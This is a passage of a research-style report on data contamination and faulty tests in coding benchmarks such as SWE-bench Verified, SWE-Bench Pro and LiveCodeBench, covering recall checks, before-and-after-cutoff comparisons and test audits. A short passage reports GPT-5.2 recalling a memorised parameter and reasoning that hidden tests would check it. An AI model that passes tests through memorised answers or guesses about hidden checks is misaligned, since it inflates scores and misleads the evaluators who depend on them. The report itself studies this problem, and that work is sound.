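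Wu and colleagues checked the method against The Stack v2, a public training set with a cutoff of September 2023, using three open models. On SWE-bench Verified, the method caught about 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones for StarCoder2. Four older methods did little better than guessing, and they rely on the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which closed models don't provide.

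This check is doubtful for two of the three models. Wu and colleagues say all three trained on The Stack v2, but StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, before that dataset's cutoff. Only StarCoder2 is a proper test, though the other two models' training data probably overlaps a good deal with The Stack v2. The first stage can also wrongly flag projects a model never saw, because new projects often reuse old code. On a different benchmark, it flagged 68 to 82 of 580 projects that were newer than the models' reported cutoffs.

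### Were the removed tasks easier?

On the public leaderboards, the first stage made no difference because every closed model tested positive for every project in both benchmarks that Wu and colleagues examined. The filtering therefore depends entirely on the second stage, in which BenchChecker removes a task if its fix was still in the project at the model's cutoff and keeps it if maintainers had rewritten or deleted that code by then. For the Claude 4 models, this leaves 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

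The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified scored up to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the remaining tasks. The largest drop was for an entry using Claude 4 Sonnet, which fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. On the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, the largest relative drop was 55.9%, for Llama 4, which solved 20 of all 128 tasks but only four of the 58 that remained. At its original rate it would have solved nine of those 58, so the 55.9% drop reflects a difference of only five tasks.

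On SWE-bench Verified, the kept tasks were harder than the removed ones, so these drops are not a reliable measure of contamination. The benchmark's creators estimated that 39% of the original 500 tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes to fix and 8% would take between one and four hours. Among the 174 tasks kept for Claude 4, the shares are 33% and 14%.

Wu and colleagues publish counts that allow a rough correction. The adjusted column below applies each model's success rate on the kept tasks in each time band to the original number of tasks in that band. The scores come from each model's best entry on the leaderboard, so the harnesses differ.

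| Model and release | All 500 tasks | Kept tasks | Kept tasks, adjusted for difficulty | Reported relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7, February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 56.8% | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 5.2% |
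| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 10.3% |

The adjustment removes most of the drop for Doubao-Seed, a ByteDance model, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. GPT-5's gap shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.1. With about 150 tasks, the standard error is roughly four points, so chance could explain GPT-5's remaining gap but could not easily explain the gaps of 11 to 13 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The same adjustment does not reduce Llama 4's drop on Multi-SWE-bench.

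Wu and colleagues report that the effect fell from about 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and they conclude that newer models generalise better. But each figure comes from a single model, GPT-4 in 2023 and Doubao-Seed in 2025. Scores for the other 2025 models on their list dropped by 8.7% to 14.7%. A relative drop also tends to look smaller when the starting score is high. In percentage points, before any adjustment, the drops are much closer, at 9.5 for GPT-4 and 7.4 for GPT-5.

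The time bands are broad, and the kept tasks could still be harder in other ways. For example, code that maintainers soon rewrite may have been more tangled than code they leave alone. A better control would be a model that had seen neither group of fixes. If it also did worse on the kept tasks, those tasks are harder. If it did equally well on both groups, exposure would more likely explain the gap in other models. Riddell and colleagues made a similar check for MBPP. The same check is difficult with SWE-bench Verified, because most of the fixes date from before 2023 and most strong models were trained later. With new tasks, a tester could run a model on issues fixed after its cutoff, wait a year or two, and see whether it had done worse on those whose fixes maintainers had since rewritten.

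The comparison also has a bias in the other direction. Maintainers have more time to rewrite old fixes before a later model's cutoff, so BenchChecker tends to classify more tasks as clean for later models (132 for GPT-4 and 174 for Claude 4). Yet Claude 4 may well have trained on older copies of the projects, or on the pages where developers discussed the fixes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. If models have seen many of the kept tasks in these ways, the comparison understates the effect of contamination.

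### Comparing passing patches with the gold patch

A tester can also look for copying in the work that models submit. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared each passing solution with the gold patch using Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. A copied gold patch would score close to 1. On refactoring tasks, which ask a model to reorganise code without changing what it does, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that asked for new tests, the averages were 0.08 to 0.11.

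Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the models wrote their solutions independently, but note that this does not rule out contamination. The refactoring patches overlap more than the figures may suggest, since a Jaccard similarity of 0.51 means that two equally long patches share about two-thirds of their added lines. Much of this overlap may not come from recall, because refactoring often moves existing code. But a few exact copies could also go unnoticed in an average over many different solutions.

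In *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared individual patches with the original fixes instead of looking at averages. Their benchmark has 60 old bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Models produced 204 passing patches. The software could fully analyse 155 of those that shared at least one line with the original fix. Five of the 155 contained that fix, and another 38 were logically equivalent to it. The researchers then read the 53 closest matches and found that 47 came from six bugs, each with few natural solutions. The models' success also had almost no correlation with a bug's age or its project's popularity.

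Close matches can also occur without recall when the issue itself gives the solution away. In one SWE-bench task, the issue suggests raising a `ValueError` when a name is empty, and the gold patch does exactly that. Wu and colleagues found such hints in 21 of 61 tasks that the top ten entries all solved and whose fixes the researchers classed as unseen.

### From recall to an inflated score

A model that recalls an answer may be able to solve the task without it, and recalling the fix doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all of the top ten entries failed even though the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of them, the models changed the wrong part of the code. One task required changing a single line in Django's timezone functions, but the model edited a function in the database code.

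A tester who wants to show that exposure raised a score needs tasks that a model would rarely solve through skill alone. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the Django task that depends on the `edit_only` parameter. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score during the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Some of the successes may have been good guesses, and OpenAI does not say how many unexposed models would have solved the same tasks.

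A model that fails to recall anything may still have trained on the answers or on semantic duplicates of them, and its developer may have tuned it not to recite text. The tester may also have prompted it poorly. OpenAI allowed 15 turns because one question often isn't enough. Model size probably affects recall too. In Liang's tests, o3-mini reproduced less code than any other model, yet it named the right file in 68% of tasks, as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It may have trained on much the same material but memorized less of the text.

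For the same reason, recall rates are a poor basis for correcting scores. If one model recites 30% of the gold patches and another recites 12%, subtracting the difference from the first model's score would not correct it. The rates do help identify tasks that need a closer look.

### The laboratories' own screens

Developers can test for recall better than outsiders, since they have the training data and unrestricted access to the model. By April 2026, two developers were mentioning memorisation in their launch announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", as Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro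 and Multilingual.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic did with the flagged tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues say it left them out of its headline scores, while Ganhotra writes that the laboratories keep reporting their headline numbers with a footnote. The difference matters when comparing models, because filtering each model's tasks separately creates the same problem as in Riddell and colleagues' comparison of StarCoderBase and Pythia.

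Ganhotra wants developers to publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. To make models comparable, they would also need to publish the list of flagged tasks, so that a tester could remove the same ones for every model. The remaining tasks may be harder than the original set, because short fixes are the easiest to reproduce from memory and often the easiest to work out. The tester should therefore report how the difficulty changed along with the new scores.

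## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Recall tests show what a model can reproduce, but not how much exposure has raised its score. Testers can look for that effect by dating every task, splitting the tasks at the model's training cutoff and comparing pass@1 before and after it. If exposure helped the model with the older tasks, its score should be lower on the newer ones.

### Why one model is not enough

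The score would also drop if the newer tasks were harder. To tell the two causes apart, the tester needs several models with different cutoffs. Harder tasks lower every model's score at the same date, while not having seen the tasks in training lowers each model's score at its own cutoff. This table shows both patterns with invented scores.

| Cause of the drop | Model and cutoff | Tasks from January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 |
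|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks from July 2024 | A, June 2024 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| | B, December 2024 | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| | C, June 2025 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Exposure | A, June 2024 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| | B, December 2024 | 65% | 65% | 55% |
| | C, June 2025 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A's scores are the same in both cases, so a tester who ran only A could not tell which cause produced them. Model C's level score in the last row doesn't show that the test is uncontaminated, because C could have seen all the tasks.

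Both causes can act at once. Suppose A falls from 60% to 45% in July 2024, while C, which has seen the tasks on both sides of that date, falls from 70% to 65%. If harder tasks cost both models the same number of points, they explain five points of A's drop and exposure explains the other ten. Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences:

effect of exposure = (A before − A after) − (C before − C after).

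The assumption that harder tasks lower both models' scores equally is doubtful. The tester can check it only at dates where neither model has a cutoff.

### GPT-4 on Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested for this pattern on a large scale, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote programs for the Codeforces problems but gave only the final answers for Project Euler.

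Both models had a cutoff of September 2021, so Roberts and colleagues could not compare different cutoffs. Instead, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, because a model is more likely to have seen a widely copied problem. If exposure helps, the model should do better on widely copied problems published before the cutoff, but copying should make no difference for problems published afterwards. If widely copied problems are simply easier, the model should do better on them in both periods.

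The table gives the odds ratio for popularity after allowing for each problem's difficulty rating. This is the factor by which the odds of passing a test change for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count. A value of 1 means no link between popularity and passing.

| Problems | GPT-4, before cutoff | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5-Turbo, before | GPT-3.5-Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
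| Codeforces (6,738 before, 1,378 after) | 1.045 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Project Euler (765 before, 72 after) | 1.478 | none solved | 1.277 | none solved |

The Codeforces effect is small. Its odds ratio of 1.045 would raise a 50% pass rate to 51.1%, while the Project Euler ratio of 1.478 would raise it to 59.6%. Popularity is only a rough guide to exposure, so these figures don't measure how much exposure raised the models' scores overall.

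For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the 95% confidence interval after the cutoff runs from 0.986 to 1.014, well below the earlier value, so the link seems to have disappeared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the later interval reaches 1.030, so the link may not have changed. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis counts each test case as a separate trial even though a program tends to pass or fail many of a problem's tests together. The Project Euler result is suggestive because a model that cannot run code has little chance of working out many of the answers. However, only 72 problems came after the cutoff, and they may have been harder.

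### Drops on LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to compare models' scores on problems from different dates. They ran 52 models on 612 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. Scores dropped on LeetCode problems released after August 2023 for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, after October or November for GPT-4o (the paper gives both), after January 2024 for Mistral's Codestral, and after April 2024 for a Claude model that, judging by the date, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

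Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. The base version of the DeepSeek model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed higher scores on the July and August contests.

The drops came at different times, close to each model's cutoff or release, as expected if exposure mattered. GPT-4 Turbo, whose listed cutoff is just before the first problem, showed no significant change over time, which makes it less likely that the later problems were suddenly harder. On AtCoder, though, all the models' scores stayed fairly level. The developers may have trained on more LeetCode solutions than AtCoder ones, but Jain and colleagues did not establish why the sites differed. Their two-month windows also contain only about 40 LeetCode problems each. For a score near 50%, the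 standard error is about eight points for one window and 11 for the difference between two.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the drops on a later and larger version of LiveCodeBench. They used difference-in-differences, with control models whose cutoffs came after the last problem. They compared problems from the 160 days before a model's cutoff with those from the 160 days after, then repeated the comparison at other dates, where exposure should produce no sudden drop.

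| Date tested | GPT-4o, cutoff October 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutoff April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | +9.0 points | +1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | +9.5 |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

A positive figure means the model lost more points than the controls. Only the figures at the models' own cutoffs differ significantly from zero. Claude's December figure is larger but very imprecise, because the data end soon afterwards. These results are the best evidence that exposure raised scores on LiveCodeBench, although they cover only two models and measure the effect only near their cutoffs.

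The method worked less well on newer models. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed almost no effect. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had an uncertain drop of 5.1 points at its July 2024 cutoff and larger drops at the April and May test dates. GPT-5's figure was −11.9 points. By the formula, this means it held up better than the controls on problems published after its cutoff, though the paper's text describes the difference the other way round. GPT-5's own exposure can't explain why it held up better. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the equal-change assumption failed for GPT-5, so its result is not reliable evidence about contamination.

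Jain and colleagues suspect that the models that did well on HumanEval but not on LiveCodeBench had overfitted to HumanEval. Scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems had a correlation of only 0.72 with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Its 33-billion-parameter version was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+ but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench. But this comparison doesn't use the models' training cutoffs, so it can't distinguish contamination from tuning towards short Python functions.

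### LiveCodeBench in 2026

LiveCodeBench no longer offers unseen problems for the newest models. According to systems-analysis.ru, its most recent public release as of 10 July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025. *HouseholdBench* (2026) reports a June 2026 knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so every problem in that release is at least a year older than the cutoff.

The top scores are also close to the maximum. *Archived Benchmark* (2026), a page from the evaluation company Vals AI, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 89.48%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

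Researchers still split problems by date, but an old split does not suit every model. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) divides LiveCodeBench into 549 problems from before August 2024 and 416 from August 2024 onward. Both sets predate Olmo 3's data cutoff, so that model may have seen problems from either set in training.

### A study in which newer code was easier

Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, reached a different result with ordinary code. They collected more than two million Python functions dated 2018 to 2023 and sampled 384 from each year. They removed the last statement of each function and asked eight coding models and assistants to supply it, usually requiring an exact match. The table shows pass@1 for four of the eight.

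| Model and assumed cutoff | 2021 code | 2022 code | 2023 code | Code from after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, September 2021 | 31.8% | 28.1% | 34.1% | 37.5% |
| StarCoder, March 2022 | 29.4% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| GitHub Copilot, April 2023 | 53.4% | 44.8% | 50.5% | 56.0% |
| Phind, August 2023 | 44.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 46.4% |

All eight models did better on the newest code, which came after all their training cutoffs, than on code from any year between 2018 and 2022. Cao and colleagues conclude that recent data may not be an ideal way to reduce contamination. They suggest that AI assistants had written some of the newer code, which made it easier for other models to predict.

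The scores mostly rise and fall together despite cutoffs almost two years apart, which suggests that the code changed. One change was in the sampling. Code up to March 2022 came from The Stack v2, while later code came only from new GitHub projects with more than 50 stars, a measure of popularity. Popular projects may contain tidier and more predictable code. New projects can also contain old functions copied from elsewhere.

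How much a model gains from having seen the code also depends on the task. A programmer can often guess a function's last line from the lines above it, so having seen the function may help little. A contest problem requires a whole program, so remembering the solution helps much more. Cao and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to assume that recent code is harder or free of familiar material, but it doesn't contradict the drops in score at GPT-4o's and Claude's cutoffs.

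They also tested whether rewriting the 2021 functions lowered scores, as it should if the models had memorised the original text. Replacing one kind of loop with another raised all eight scores, by 1.7 to 11.4 points. Renaming variables to synonyms lowered three scores, raised four and left one unchanged. Adding code to measure each function's running time or memory use lowered all eight, by 1.9 to 15.9 points.

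The rise in scores after changing loops is probably weak evidence about memorisation. The published scores after the change are consistent with a group of 122 functions, apparently those with a suitable loop, while the original scores cover all 384. Functions with loops may simply have easier last lines. A fair test would compare the same 122 functions before and after the change. A lower score after adding measurement code doesn't prove memorisation either, because the extra code could interfere with the output of a model that was never trained on the function.

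### Uncertain cutoffs

The comparison depends on the model's cutoff date, which some developers don't publish, and asking the model is a poor substitute for documentation. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with the models' output when asked and with its own estimates. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025, the model's answer is April 2024, and the benchmark finds two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. Amazon gives no date for Nova Lite. The model's answer is October 2021, while the benchmark's estimate is February 2023.

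When a developer gives no cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is a cautious way to find unseen problems, but it can make a drop in scores harder to see, because some problems counted as "before" the cutoff may have appeared after training ended. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests models on different versions of software libraries, leaves the Qwen3.5 models out of its cutoff analysis because Alibaba publishes no cutoff date for them.

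Published cutoff dates can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues list StarCoder2's approximate cutoff as 1 January 2023, although its training set, The Stack v2, runs to September 2023. When the listed cutoff is too early, tasks the model may have trained on are counted as unseen. Suppose a tester has six months of evenly spaced tasks after the listed cutoff, but the real cutoff came three months later. Half of those tasks could have been in the training data, and the measured drop in score would be about half its true size.

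Later training stages may also include newer material. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo's training included more, which might explain why the link between its scores and problems' popularity on GitHub didn't clearly disappear after the cutoff. The safest date for a comparison is therefore the end of all training, if the developer discloses it.

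### Drops without contamination and contamination without drops

Even with the right cutoff date, a model can score lower on later tasks without having seen the answers to earlier ones. It knows less about events and software that appeared after its training, and often less about those that appeared shortly before. Zhang and Stadie showed this with forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions, although none could have seen the answers. When all five were tested on questions from the same short period, the differences almost disappeared.

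Something similar happens with code that depends on changing libraries. In *LibEvoBench*, scores on changing library functions fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the models' cutoffs and by another 8.3 points beyond them, while scores on stable functions stayed level. The proposed explanation is that newer versions had accumulated less code for models to learn from. This should affect contest problems that need only basic Python less than repository tasks. The effect makes it harder to interpret results such as the one in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), where Gemini 3 Pro did better on Linux kernel bugs fixed before its cutoff than on later ones.

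Contamination can also be present without a drop in scores at the training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions. On the reworded problems, GPT-4o's scores no longer showed a clear drop at its cutoff. If the drop had occurred because later problems required harder algorithms, it should have remained. The result suggests that familiar wording had helped GPT-4o, although the rewording could also have changed how clear or difficult the problems were.

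In another experiment, the researchers tested eight models on questions that o4-mini had written from scientific papers published before and after the models' cutoffs. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on the later papers. When the researchers instead removed words from the papers' abstracts and asked three of the models to fill them in, all three scored lower on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The models may have seen the earlier papers in training, but only the fill-in questions repeated the papers' wording.

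Contest authors reuse standard techniques, and a problem published after the cutoff may be a semantic duplicate of one that is years old. Exposure during training can then raise the model's scores on both sides of the cutoff, so the drop in scores after the cutoff understates the total benefit of exposure.

### How many later tasks a comparison needs

For a newly released model, there may be few tasks from after its cutoff. If a model solves a share p₁ of n₁ tasks before the cutoff and p₂ of n₂ tasks after it, the standard error of the difference is roughly

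√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 200 tasks on each side of the cutoff and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is five points, so a ten-point drop is only just distinguishable from chance. Detecting a five-point drop would take about 800 tasks on each side. Running the model several times on each task averages out the randomness in its answers, but it doesn't make a small set of tasks more representative. Comparing two models on the same tasks helps more, because an unusually hard set usually lowers both scores.

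A tester who only wants to rank two models can skip measuring the drop and use only tasks published after both models' cutoffs. Jain and colleagues did this for their main comparison with the DeepSeek models, using problems published from September 2023 onward. That left 349 of the 511 code-generation problems then in the benchmark, and they estimated that the smaller sample could shift scores by 1 to 2 points. Fewer tasks remain when the newer model's cutoff is later, unless someone keeps collecting new ones.

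## Auditing the tasks and their tests

Even when no model has seen the tasks, a benchmark can rank models wrongly because its tests reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones. Benchmarks built from GitHub are prone to this because their hidden tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue, and the contributor wrote them to confirm that particular fix, not to judge every possible one. Such faults can change the ranking when they affect some models' scores more than others'. For example, one model may happen to choose the function name that a test requires, while another chooses an equally good name and fails.

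### Four kinds of fault

A test is too strict if it enforces a detail that the task leaves open. OpenAI gives the example of pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code, and the issue is that its diagram generator ignores type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. That name appears nowhere in the issue, so a model can solve the problem, call its function something else, and fail with an import error.

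Other tests check behaviour that the task never mentions. The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a mathematics library function that solves equations of the form xⁿ ≡ a (mod p). According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original pull request fixed two other issues with the same function, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

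Tests can also check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a task to add a cache to a program called Flipt. The tests cover only the error cases, so a solution passes even if its function for reading from the cache never finds anything and its function for writing does nothing.

A misleading prompt points the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

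### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faults like these. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it reported a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks and checked unstated requirements in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other problems.

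The 59.4% is a share of a hard subset and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Their tests accept at least some natural solutions, since o3 passed them reliably, but some of the tests may check too little. An audit limited to failures will miss most faults of that kind.

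A small check by the research organisation METR (2026) suggests that tests seldom reject valid patches. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. However, METR did not pick out hard tasks, and faulty tests can also reject patches that are wrong. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they had rejected one.

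Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the tests for each task, and flagged the task as faulty only if both models found that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On 206 tasks with known answers, the two models caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In total, they flagged 117 tasks (23%). The top 30 leaderboard entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

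A low pass rate could mean that the flagged tasks are hard. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude loosen the tests, checked that the gold patch still passed and the unfixed code still failed, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. This time 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so as a control they also made Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% passed. Many of the patches that passed in the control were incomplete fixes, so some of the 61% are probably wrong too.

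If all the newly passing patches counted as correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. The differences between these gains matter most for a comparison, and they are as large as 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries.

Tests that check too little distort the ranking in the same way. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write plausible but wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified and then write tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 entries that had passed the original tests. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, while the second entry lost only 12 points and moved into first.

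Some of the new tests may be too strict. In django-10973, the issue requires Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. Yu and colleagues' test uses a non-string password and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-string passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the conversion an unstated requirement.

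### How faulty tests reward memory

When a test requires a name that appears only in the original fix, a model that has memorized the fix can pass, but an equally able model that has never seen it will probably fail. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have such tests, and two models each solve 352 of the other 440. If one model has memorized the required names for 30 of the 60 and the other has memorized none, the first scores 76.4% and the second 70.4%. As models improve, fewer of the sound tasks separate them, so the faulty tasks have more influence on the ranking.

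The Django task with the `edit_only` parameter is an example, since the issue text alone gave a model little reason to add it. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This was one of the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. OpenAI concludes that models trained on the tasks are more likely to succeed because they have information that the issue leaves out.

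Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model may also pass such a test without remembering the solution, by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from the project's code. They give four examples of tasks that human reviewers had cleared but both of their judges flagged for missing details, such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly all the top entries had passed these tasks, perhaps because most programmers would make the same choice. To separate inference from recall, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing detail with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. If only newer models can supply the detail from the issue alone, they have probably seen it in training.

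### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. By July 2026, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had two groups review those tasks.

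In one review, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and then a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

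OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers but did not name a replacement. The table lists its results alongside those of other audits, which defined faults differently.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | about 82 faulty |
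| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | all 500 | 117 with tests that are too strict |
| OpenAI's agents and researcher, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | 200 broken |
| OpenAI's engineers, SWE-Bench Pro | the same 286 | 249 broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro | all 731 | 258 with tests that are too strict |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | all 731 | 391 repaired, 89 removed |

The last row counts repairs rather than broken tasks. For 223 of the repairs, Dan and colleagues changed only the files that run the tests, for instance to stop a script from testing the whole project when testing a small part was enough.

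### What a 30% fault rate implies about the highest score

Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that passed only the sound tasks in SWE-Bench Pro could not score much above 70%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks are easier than they should be because their tests check too little. A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing, following the project's conventions or remembering the fix.

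The fault rate therefore can't be used to calculate a maximum score or to correct a reported score. Dividing a score of 60% by 0.7, for example, would wrongly assume that the model failed every broken task. But with faults this common, a difference of a few points between two leading models could come entirely from faults.

Repairing the tasks gives a better idea of what models can do. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. One repaired task involved a program that lists installed Mac applications. Its hidden test expected the name `Sample`, but the instructions led models to report `Sample.app`. After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tested solved the task. Dan and colleagues also examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repairs, every model set-up had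 failed 18 of them. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

These scores don't show what models would have achieved on the original tasks under fair grading. The team removed 89 tasks, and clearer instructions can make a task easier. The original fixes are also older than the models, so memorization may still contribute to the 99.4%.

### Unpublished labels and commercial interests

Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can check the disputed cases or recalculate scores on the tasks that OpenAI considers sound. Aggarwal and Hu have released their data, and Dan and colleagues their repaired tasks, but neither release shows which 200 or 249 tasks OpenAI counted.

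OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks stay in use. In February, The Decoder noted a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open models. The Stack reported that the July retraction coincided with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the company's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and passed that of Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

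OpenAI, however, had built SWE-bench Verified itself, and it used its own model as one of its main examples of contamination. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did, and the version of its index described in *Coding Agent Index Methodology* doesn't include the benchmark. Several members of Dan's team work at Scale AI, which developed SWE-Bench Pro and has good reason to defend it, and they too found many faulty tasks. The case against the original benchmark therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's word, although the exact percentages do.

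How auditors choose tasks also introduces bias. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks by looking at o3's failures. If a tester removed the faulty ones from the benchmark, o3 would lose few passes, while another model might lose many. Dan and colleagues' audit has a milder version of this problem. They reviewed every task, but they also used the failed attempts of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for faulty tasks, which may have favoured those models.

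### Answers in the issue text and the test environment

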